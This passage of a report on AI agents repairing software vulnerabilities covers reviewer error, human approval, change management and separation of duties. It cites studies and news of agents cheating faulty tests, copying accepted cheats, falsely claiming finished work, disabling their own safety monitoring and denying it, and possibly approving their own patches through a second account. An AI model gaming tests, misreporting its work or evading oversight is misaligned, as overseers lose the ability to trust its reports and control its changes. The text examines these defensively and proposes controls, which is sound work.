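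A rejection that counts as a false alarm may still point to a real defect. In the same study, 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches described a real defect that the official Django fix also had. Under the study's rules, the reviewer was wrong to block these patches, but a maintainer might want the defects recorded as new findings.

A different model raises some false alarms of its own. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 unmatched complaints from the other companies' models to gaps in those models' knowledge. In 136 of these, the complaint was that a feature or tool did not exist, when it probably did. This error is most likely with recent software, because one model's training may include a release that another's does not.

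### When separate agents stop being independent

Agents that start out independent can lose that independence by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

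Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A company with a shared record of past repairs should therefore remove rejected patches from what its repair agents read, rather than just label them.

A fresh session also reduced cheating here. Among agents that moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 per cent. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Warnings were much less effective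 once the system had accepted the cheat.

The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates do not measure how often cheating would start among ordinary repair agents.

Agents can also agree on a mistake without cheating. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, an online commentary, adds that an arbiter agent made the final decisions. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work alone on separate parts of the code. The agents working alone found 21 vulnerabilities when they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, according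 to ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*.

The agents working as a group found many vulnerabilities that the separate agents missed, and PentesterLab reports that the two sets overlapped surprisingly little. It also reports in its summary that agents agree far too easily, fail to share decisive evidence and can repeat one mistake at scale. Discussion can therefore widen a search but weaken the review of the findings. To keep the wider search without weakening the review, agents could share leads freely, with each reviewer recording a verdict before reading any others.

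A reviewer that sees an earlier verdict may just confirm it. Song describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and only agreed with them. The pilot was small and is weak evidence by itself, but a second reviewer that receives the first reviewer's approval along with the patch is in the same position.

Reviewers that never communicate can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. The two models that graded patches for 1Password both used the faulty Linux answer key, so using models from two companies gave little protection against its error. flyingpenguin reports that the automatic grades across the whole study matched the researchers' own judgment only 65.9 per cent of the time.

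Using more capable models may not reduce the overlap in their errors. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that tested more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more highly correlated. A better reviewer still accepts fewer wrong patches, but other good models may be more likely to accept the same ones.

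A company can measure how often two AI reviewers accept the same wrong patches in its own code. It needs past patches that looked sound at the time, some of which later proved wrong, and should also include some that its current agent has just written. Each reviewer judges the patches without seeing the other's verdict. If each accepts 40 per cent of the wrong patches and their errors are independent, both will accept about 16 per cent. If they actually both accept close to 40 per cent, the company would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check, such as hidden tests, than on a third reviewer.

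## Human approval and the record of faults

Most products already include a different kind of check, a person who approves each fix. That person may know things nobody told the model, such as that the phone app streams photographs without declaring their length. They can also reject a patch that works but that the company doesn't want, and they can be held responsible for the decision.

Human approval helps only if the approver examines the patch. An approver who just trusts the agent will pass the same wrong patches that the agent passed. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines a closely related term, over-reliance, as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

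*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured this effect outside software, on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Help based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the help brought no clear gain, and people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answer more than half the time.

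### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, in which the agent asks to take an action such as running a command. However, they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes.

Most of these commands are probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who refuses 3 requests in 100 can stop at most 3 bad ones. Team Atlanta found that, for the best agents, roughly 20 in 100 patches that passed their tests were wrong. At that rate, someone who refused 3 of 100 such patches would let at least 17 wrong ones through.

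Developers are more selective about code than about commands. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 71.5 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub, but only 43 per cent of Copilot's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which used a different sample, found that projects accepted 83.8 per cent of agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0 per cent of human ones. Of the agent-assisted requests that projects merged, 54.9 per cent had no changes after submission. The share for human requests was similar, so merging a change unaltered is normal and doesn't show that nobody read it.

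Agents' pull requests often show few signs of human involvement. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand and found that 79.1 per cent had no visible exchange of feedback and no changes added by a reviewer. People had visibly stepped in on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but on only 1 of Codex's 167. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6 per cent had reviews only from other agents and 8.1 per cent only from people. Actual human oversight may be higher, since a maintainer can read a change without commenting, and a developer can correct an agent's work before opening the pull request.

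Studies conflict on whether human review is getting weaker. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. Reviewers also wrote about 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines by the end. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. These results are consistent with people getting used to agents and looking less closely. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and better agent code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

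*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for human work. However, in 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as an author.

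The two trends are compatible. More agent changes may now get a human review while each reviewer looks less closely.

### Whether approvers notice danger

Telling well-placed trust from inattention requires planting a bad request and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

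An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making the classifier the default in place of most prompts, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But the testers caught only 5 per cent after 50 prompts, and a real developer could do several times better and still miss most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

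Developers probably pay less attention to a command that pops up during other work than to a pull request they have opened to review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't.

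These are self-reports from volunteers, but they point to a gap in how repairs are reviewed. While diagnosing the upload fault, an agent might read a file of passwords, or make the PoC fail by changing a setting on the test machine. Neither action would appear in the patch, so even a careful code reviewer would miss it. In the survey, 69 per cent of the developers also agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents.

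### An experiment with a false human label

People can also distrust AI patches too much. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, with one patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each, and chose the better patch without knowing who had written it. The researchers then falsely said that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let the participant choose again. The participant's first choice got the AI label half the time and the human label the other half.

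After the researchers removed unusable responses, 93 people and 372 choices remained.

| Participants | Switched when their choice got the AI label | Switched when it got the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 79 students | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) |
| 14 professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 32 of 186 (17.2%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |

The odds of switching were about three times as high after an AI label (odds ratio 3.01). Some people would have changed their minds anyway, as the 12 who moved towards the supposed AI patch did, so the label itself accounts for roughly 11 percentage points of the switching rate. The label made no difference among the 14 professionals, but that sample is too small to rule out an effect. Participants kept their choice in 83 per cent of cases after being told that an AI had written it.

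The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers catch wrong patches, because every patch in it was correct. Each had passed its tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that it fixed the fault without changing other behaviour. Participants who switched were replacing one sound patch with another. Suspicion of AI might make reviewers read wrong patches more carefully, or it might only make them reject good ones. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and attitudes may have changed as models improved.

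The participants' reasons are more relevant to approval. The researchers had told everyone that the patches passed the relevant tests. Students mentioned security in 49 per cent of their explanations and professionals in 27 per cent, while professionals more often discussed how easy the code was to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have assumed the patches were correct because of the tests. If so, telling experienced approvers that a patch has passed its tests may encourage them to review its style when they need to check its logic.

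People can prefer human work and still show automation bias. The participants had an alternative on the same screen and plenty of time to compare, while an approver with one patch and a long queue has no alternative to compare it with and little time.

### The cost of judging a patch

Reviewing a patch carefully may take as much effort as writing it. Mierczuk and colleagues argue in their 1Password study that to be confident a patch for a complicated fault is right, a reviewer often needs at least as much understanding as a programmer would need to write a good one. Wheeler quotes this argument in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the software-security group OpenSSF. If most of the agent's patches are wrong, reviewers will spend most of their time reading code they then reject.

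For example, to see what is wrong with the narrow patch for the upload fault, an approver must know that HTTP allows requests with no declared length, how the gateway treats a false length, and how the phone app sends photographs. Someone who knows all that could write the sound patch in a few minutes.

The strength of the argument depends on what would happen without the agent. The table assumes that a hard patch takes four hours to write and four to review, and that the agent keeps trying until the reviewer accepts a patch. It uses two success rates from the patching studies, PatchBench's 59 per cent for the best agent and 1Password's disputed 26 per cent.

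| Who does the work | Human hours per good patch |
|---|---|
| A person writes the patch and nobody reviews it | 4 |
| A person writes it and a colleague reviews it | 8 |
| An agent that is right 59% of the time writes it and a person reviews it | 6.8 |
| An agent that is right 26% of the time writes it and a person reviews it | 15.4 |

These sums assume that reviewers never make mistakes, that people write good patches on the first try, and that every new attempt needs a full review. A second review of the same fault should be quicker. The table still shows that the argument is strongest against a weak agent, or where an expert would have fixed the fault without review. If a colleague would have reviewed the human patch anyway, a good agent can save time even when reviewing is as hard as writing.

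Better evidence could make review easier. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that attaches a three-part test to each patch. The PoC must work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again once the agent removes the patch. The last part helps rule out a false success, such as a PoC that stopped working because the test machine had crashed. All 23 of the system's patches passed. The median patch changed only eight lines, which also makes review easier.

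But the narrow upload patch would pass this test too, because all three parts use the same PoC. The agent itself transcribed the results of running the programs, and the researchers did not repeat the runs. They say their sample doesn't measure general correctness or whether maintainers would accept the patches. They also did not test whether the evidence helped anyone review a patch faster or more accurately.

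A randomised trial in late 2024 measured review time, though for a different kind of help. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) tested a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed patch. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these patches, because they felt they had to check them as well. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, probably because reviewers checked less and left the job to the code's author. Extra material can therefore add to the work of a review, and a faster review does not necessarily provide the same scrutiny.

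Approvers probably benefit most from evidence they can judge without reconstructing the whole diagnosis. For the upload patch, this could be a short list, compiled independently of the fixing agent, of requests that the server handles differently after the change. If the list shows that the server used to accept a small photograph with no declared length and now refuses it, the product's owner can see the problem at once. To test this idea, researchers could give some reviewers the list and others only the patch, include some wrong patches, and compare the hours each group spends and the mistakes it makes.

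### What a silent repair leaves out

An approver can judge a change as a repair only if the agent presents it as one. Suppose an agent notices the faulty length check while adding a feature to the upload service. It replaces the check with a byte count and describes the change as tidying up. The patch may be sound, and a person may have approved it, but the agent reported no finding, so the company has no record that customers' servers were at risk.

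A record of findings lets people count how often a fault comes back. The public entries for Hono, for example, show that its limit on request size failed three times in nine months, so the limit might need a redesign. This pattern would have been much harder to see if an agent had repaired each fault without recording it.

The company also loses the chance to learn how the fault arose. Several services may have copied the length check from one template, the test suite may never simulate the phone app, or the agent may have written the faulty check itself a month earlier. An agent that repairs its own mistakes without reporting them makes its error rate look lower than it is, and the company may give it more freedom as a result.

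Any other companies that run the upload software also need to know which versions are vulnerable so they can decide how urgently to update. An administrator who reads "tidy upload handling" in the release notes may reasonably wait for next month's maintenance, but an attacker who compares the two versions can work out what the change was for. Nobody knows to search the old logs, either, to find out whether someone had already exploited the fault.

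A sensible threshold for recording a fault is whether the faulty code had reached a release or a running service. Programmers routinely correct their own errors before anyone else runs the code, and recording each one would make the important faults hard to find. The record doesn't have to be public at first. For example, the PHP developers kept theirs secret while they worked on the fix.

### How fault counts fall while faults do not

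Silent repair also distorts the count of recorded findings, the number managers are most likely to watch. That count is the number of faults in the code, times the share detected, times the share of detected faults that are recorded. If a smaller share is recorded, the count falls just as it would if there were fewer faults.

Suppose developers introduce 100 faults each quarter, detection catches 80 of them, and a tenth of all fixes are wrong. The company records all 80 findings in one quarter, but in the next, an agent repairs 50 of the 80 without recording them.

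| | Every finding recorded | 50 silent repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Faults introduced | 100 | 100 |
| Faults detected | 80 | 80 |
| Findings recorded | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong fixes | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong fixes with a finding to recheck | 8 | 3 |
| Faults still in the software | 28 | 28 |

Recorded findings fall by more than 60 per cent, but the software is no safer. If developers had introduced twice as many faults in the second quarter, with the same shares detected and recorded, the count would still have fallen from 80 to 60. A manager might conclude that the code was improving and spend less on testing. A manager could also make the opposite error, because a better detector raises the count even when the code hasn't got worse.

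The history of code changes is only a partial substitute for a record of findings. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studied follow-up fixes to agents' earlier work. Agents wrote every change in 76.4 per cent of the fix requests they opened. Those changes are public and show what the code became, but they need not record that there was a fault, which versions had it or who could have exploited it.

A log of the agent's actions would help to fill the gap, but only 20 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing those actions. The agent's own account is not enough, because 41 per cent in the same survey said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety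 monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

The software that carries out the agent's commands should therefore write the log and keep it where the agent can't edit it. The agent can still draft the finding, since it often has the most information about the fault. A reviewer can then compare the log with the findings and investigate any change to a security check that has no matching finding.

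## Change management and who may put a fix into production

Comparing an agent's log with its findings can expose an unapproved change, but only after the agent has made it. Change management is meant to prevent such changes. It is the procedure an organisation follows before it alters "production", the systems its customers and staff use.

Someone requests the change and gives a reason. Someone who knows the system then assesses the likely impact, and an approver accepts or refuses the change. Operators deploy an approved change with a rollback plan for undoing it, and later review whether it worked. In the upload example, the impact assessment is a good chance to catch the narrow patch, because the assessor should ask which programs send photographs and would then learn about the phone app.

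Unlike rolling back a new feature, rolling back a security fix restores the fault it was meant to remove. By the time the old upload code is restored, attackers may have compared the two versions and worked out how to exploit the fault. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, requires businesses that handle payment cards to have procedures for dealing with a failed change and returning "to a secure state", which restoring the old upload code would not do. The rollback plan for a security fix therefore needs temporary protection that can stay in place while developers correct the patch.

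### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, sorts changes into three types, which differ in how they get approval.

| Type | How approval works | An agent's fix of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approves a whole category in advance, with fixed steps | Restarting the server that still runs the old upload code |
| Normal | Someone assesses and approves the individual change | Replacing the length check with a byte count |
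| Emergency | A smaller group approves quickly, and much of the paperwork follows later | The same byte count, while attackers are crashing the service |

Standard changes save the most time because nobody has to approve them on the day. Approving them in advance is reasonable when the approver can know exactly what will happen, as with a restart. But a category such as "security patches written by our agent" describes only the purpose of the changes. A manager who approved that category would have approved both the narrow patch and the byte count without seeing either.

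Installing another company's update falls in between, since the code is new but the steps are familiar. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* allows an AI system to choose and install patches across a network if a responsible person authorises it. Depending on the risk, that person may give one blanket approval or approve each system separately.

Emergency changes get less scrutiny, so an agent should not classify its own fix as an emergency change. It might do so just because its instructions stress speed. A person, or a monitoring system that the agent doesn't control, should declare the emergency. Containment can often limit the harm first and give the approver more time.

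The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code uses a classifier to decide, based on risk, whether each change needs approval from nobody, one person or two people (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Unlike a list of standard changes, which is agreed in advance, the classifier sets the level of approval after an agent has written the code. If such a classifier relied on the agent's description of the change, a security fix labelled "tidy upload handling" could get less review than it needed.

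### Rules that separate the author from the approver

PCI DSS and NIST's catalogue of security controls both divide power over changes, but with different degrees of strictness.

| Rule | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Someone other than the author reviews the code, and a manager who is neither author nor reviewer approves its release | Custom software that people review by hand before release |
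| PCI DSS 6.5.4 | Separate roles for development and production, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live | Systems covered by the standard |
| NIST CM-3 | The organisation reviews each controlled change, accepts or refuses it, and keeps a record | Moderate- and high-impact systems |
| NIST CM-3(1) | Software blocks a change until approval arrives | High-impact systems |
| NIST CM-5 | The organisation restricts who can make changes | Systems at every level |
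| NIST CM-5(4) | Two qualified people approve and carry out the change | Optional |

Requirement 6.2.3.1 of PCI DSS involves three people, but it applies only if the company reviews code by hand, and the standard also accepts automated reviews. A company whose agents write the code and whose tools review it may therefore be exempt from this requirement, although it must still satisfy Requirement 6.5.4.

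The rule also leaves some doubt about who counts as the author. If a developer asks an agent for a patch, the agent wrote the code, so the developer could review it. But if the developer mistakenly told the agent to refuse requests with no declared length, they would make the same mistake when reviewing the patch. Treating that developer as an author better fits the standard's aim of catching errors.

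Requirement 6.5.4 allows for small teams in which one person does both jobs. The company can add other controls, such as giving that person separate accounts for development and production. Separate accounts leave a clear record of who did what, but the same person still makes both decisions.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes controls on changes to systems, as well as those on separation of duties and independent assessors. Its latest release, 5.2.0 of August 2025, left CM-3 and CM-5 unchanged, although NIST intended the revision to help organisations manage the risks of software updates and patches. CM-3 expressly covers changes that remediate vulnerabilities, so an agent's security fix is not exempt. CM-4 requires somebody with the right expertise to analyse a change's effects on security and privacy before anyone carries it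 out.

NIST requires the stronger versions of these controls only for some systems. CSF Tools' reference page *CM-3* lists testing before a change in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, but the automatic block only in the high-impact baseline. Open Security Architecture's *CM-05 Access Restrictions for Change* does not include the two-person rule in any baseline. The operator of a moderate-impact system must therefore limit who can make changes, but does not need software that checks each change for approval.

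Under the two-person rule, both people must be able to judge whether a change correctly carries out what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty among different people to make collusion harder. Rotating it among copies of one model would achieve little, since each copy would tend to miss the same mistakes.

Listed American companies face similar checks under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers to report on the controls behind their accounts. Auditors who test those controls typically sample changes to a financial system and look for evidence that somebody tested and approved each one. They also check whether any developer can put code into production alone. An agent that could both write and deploy code for a billing system would probably fail that last check, though a photo-upload service would probably fall outside the audit.

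In its AI principles, the PCI Security Standards Council advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, because they cannot accept responsibility. AI systems may write, test and deploy software as individual steps, but a person should oversee the whole process and be responsible for it. Each system should have its own limited credentials, which the company can easily revoke. These principles are only guidance, but a company that uses AI must still meet every PCI DSS requirement that applies to it.

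A company can require a separate approver and still follow the advice of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* from AWS lists "treating remediation as separate from discovery" as a mistake, because the people making the repair lose context and may fix symptoms instead of causes. This is CSET's argument for having the finder draft the fix. But AWS, which offers an agent for this work, recommends sending each finding and its suggested fix to the team that owns the code.

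### Approval boards and the DORA surveys

Separate approval can also be slow. Many large organisations send each change to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that wrote the change. Evidence against these boards comes mainly from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme that surveys people who build and run software.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in its 2019 survey, teams that needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager performed worse at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

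Surveys from 2014 to 2017 gave similar results. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes an analysis of these surveys from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Cloudflare avoids such batches by spreading its releases out. A board that meets every two weeks would delay a patch by a week on average, longer than the five days Cloudflare takes to get its most urgent fixes into production.

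These surveys are limited because respondents are volunteers describing their own organisations, and the results are correlations. Octopus Deploy notes that some companies create a board after a series of failed deployments. If boards are more common where systems are fragile, a board could prevent some failures and still leave its company with an average failure rate.

Change fail rate also misses the most important mistake in a security fix, which is leaving the vulnerability open. If such a patch breaks nothing, nobody is likely to count it as a failed change. The surveys therefore offer little evidence about whether boards catch incomplete repairs.

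Other evidence suggests that boards are poor filters. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, of about a million production changes. Boards approved over 90 per cent of major changes, and at some firms they refused none in 2019. Teams may have brought only well-prepared changes, perhaps because they expected a review, but a board that refused nothing all year did not itself block any bad changes.

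In a separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but that sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or failure rates. Forrester blames the use of heavy procedures for low-risk changes.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the work is under way, with automated tests before release and monitoring afterwards. High-risk changes would get extra attention. The board would coordinate between teams and decide larger business questions, such as whether to accept more risk to release sooner. DORA also wants the ordinary process to be fast enough for emergencies, so that teams don't need a weaker process for them.

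Peer review still requires someone other than the author to approve a change, and DORA recommends it partly for that reason. The surveys are evidence against using distant approvers, who may not understand the code, but they do not support letting authors approve their own work. They also predate coding agents, so the peers in them were human. An AI reviewer that shares the fixer's blind spots would be a weaker check than a human peer.

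DORA's 2025 survey associated greater use of AI with faster software delivery but also less stable releases. Anthropic reports a better result for Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40 per cent.

The team has an agent with a fresh context review each change before the author proposes it, and further agents look for bugs and security problems. Unresolved findings block the change. Anthropic's staff use new features first, and the company then releases them gradually. Wang says the goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without more reverts or incidents. One person would not be enough to satisfy PCI DSS's rule for manual reviews.

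The lower revert rate is encouraging, but it does not show that less human review was safe. The team changed several things over the same period and had no comparison group. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40 per cent, reverts would still have risen by 20 per cent. The revert rate also excludes mistakes that the team did not notice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in AI review. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that in November the company launched a beta version of a set of agents that review pull requests.

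### Enforcing the separation with accounts and signatures

Documenting a procedure does not ensure that people or agents follow it. Swedbank, a Swedish bank, had documented change controls before the outage that High Scalability discusses, but its regulator found that none of them caught the failure to follow procedure. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that written instructions alone did not restrain agents, while enforcement outside the model greatly reduced harmful actions but also blocked some legitimate ones.

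A company can enforce the separation by giving each job its own account, with only the permissions that job needs. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and the company releases its software from the main branch. For the upload fix, the accounts might look like this:

| Account | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Read code and logs, and file findings | Change code |
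| Fixer | Write to its own branch and propose a merge | Write to the main branch, change its rules or reach production |
| Approver | Accept or refuse one version of the patch | Edit that version |
| Build service | Turn the merged code into a package and sign a record of it | Change the source code or approve it |
| Deployer | Install packages that have a valid record and approval | Write, approve or build code |
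| Closer | Test the running servers and close the finding | Deploy code |

The scanner reads the upload code and reports a finding. If an attacker has planted instructions in one of the files, the scanner may follow them, but its account cannot change the code. The scanner can run the proof of concept on an isolated copy of the service, where a crash does no harm.

The fixer writes the patch on its own branch. The hosting platform then runs automated jobs to test that branch. These jobs should hold no production passwords or keys, because they run code that the fixer wrote, and that code could send the secrets back to the fixer.

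**Review.** The main branch is protected, so the platform blocks direct changes to it and accepts a merge only after the required tests pass and a required reviewer approves. The company can assign reviewers by file, so that the team responsible for uploads reviews this patch. The files that define the tests and reviewers need the same protection, or the fixer could weaken a check in the same patch that the check should have stopped.

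Approval should also apply to one exact version. Otherwise the fixer could get approval for the byte count, then raise the limit to 100 megabytes before the merge. Software can identify the version by its hash, or fingerprint. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that applies this rule to Makefiles, files of build instructions. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the exact text the person read, so any later edit invalidates it. Code-hosting platforms offer a similar setting that cancels an approval when the author adds to the patch.

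Other developers may change the main branch between a patch's review and its merge. The Claude Code team uses a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest main branch with the patch applied. This catches some conflicts between changes that are sound on their own. But no reviewer has read the combined code, even though the patch is unchanged. A cautious company could require a new approval if someone else has changed the upload code since the review.

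Servers usually run a package built from the source code, so the approver has not read exactly what goes live. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software as companies build and distribute it, addresses this with a record called provenance, which identifies the package by its hash and lists the source code and build process that produced it. At SLSA's second level for builds, a hosted build service signs the record. At the third, the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building. The fixer therefore cannot produce a valid record for a package it built itself, unless it controls the build service.

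**Deployment.** Before installing the package, the deployer checks its signature and hash, and confirms that the record names the version that was merged with approval. A related NIST control, CM-14, blocks chosen software from being installed unless it carries a digital signature the organisation recognises. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, guidance from the US government programme that authorises cloud services, accepts hashes where signatures are unavailable. In that case, the company must keep its list of approved hashes where the fixer cannot edit it.

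**Closure.** The closer compares the code running on each server with the approved version, then repeats the tests before closing the finding.

None of these controls can verify that the patch is correct. If the reviewer misses the mistake, the narrow patch can go from the fixer's branch to all six servers with a valid signature at every stage.

### Shared credentials and agents that approve one another

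The separation fails if the scanner, fixer and deployer share one credential, which a company might allow to save time. That credential needs every permission that any of the three needs, so the scanner can change code and deploy it. Instructions planted in a file the scanner reads could then affect production. The log would record every action under one name, and revoking the credential would stop all three agents at once.

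An agent that works on a developer's computer with the developer's credentials could approve its own patch if it can also use a separate agent account. It would propose the patch from the agent account and approve it as the developer, and the platform would record two parties and accept the merge. The agent should therefore have no access to any credential that can approve its work. PCI DSS applies its access rules to the service accounts that programs use as well as to people's accounts.

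Separate credentials do not stop two agents from approving each other's patches, and every patch would then have an approver other than its author. This can happen without collusion, for example if both agents run on the same model or have instructions to keep the queue short. GitHub's option to count an AI reviewer's approval makes mutual approval possible if administrators give the AI's approval too much weight.

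The fixer could also start its own reviewer, choose what the reviewer reads and tell it what to look for. In L3M, an agent cannot grant itself authority, and any agent it starts begins with no more authority than it has. Eisenach and colleagues proved these limits mathematically for the permission records that agents can write. Under these limits, a fixer that cannot approve patches could not give that power to a reviewer it started.

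Companies on ordinary platforms can apply the same principle when they choose who counts as an approver. They should exclude every account that a fixing agent can use, start or instruct. If they let agents review each other's patches, they should also require at least one approval from a person. They should restrict the power to edit branch rules in the same way, because an agent with that power could remove the required approval, merge its patch and then restore the rule.

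## Automated response in security and site operations

During an attack or an outage, waiting for change management can do more damage than a hasty repair, which is why ITIL allows emergency changes. Agents now work under these conditions too. Some watch for intruders, others keep services running, and many can change live systems themselves.

### From alert to recovery

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a revision of NIST's main guide to this work, Special Publication 800-61. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, teams usually finished with an incident in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

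Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment on a laptop, and the attacker uses the employee's password to reach a file server.

| Stage | What the team does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Uses software to pick suspicious events out of a very large number | The laptop contacts an address known for malware |
| Triage | Checks that an incident has really happened and how urgent it is | An analyst rules out a harmless explanation |
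| Investigation | Establishes what happened, why, and which systems it affected | Logs show that the attacker also signed in to the server |
| Containment | Stops the incident from spreading | The team cuts both machines off from the network |
| Removal of the cause | Deletes malware and closes the attacker's ways in | The team removes the malware and changes the password |
| Recovery | Restores systems and confirms that they work | The team rebuilds the server from a clean backup |

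The stages overlap. A team often contains an incident before it knows how the attacker got in, and it may start restoring some systems while it investigates others.

Containment can make an incident look finished. Taking the laptop off the network stops its alerts, but the malware is still on the disk and the attacker still has the password. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long each containment measure should last, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround. They also warn that a superficial search can leave an attacker active on other machines indefinitely. An agent that cleaned the laptop and closed the finding would, like the narrow patch, deal only with the part of the problem that raised the alarm.

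### Playbooks

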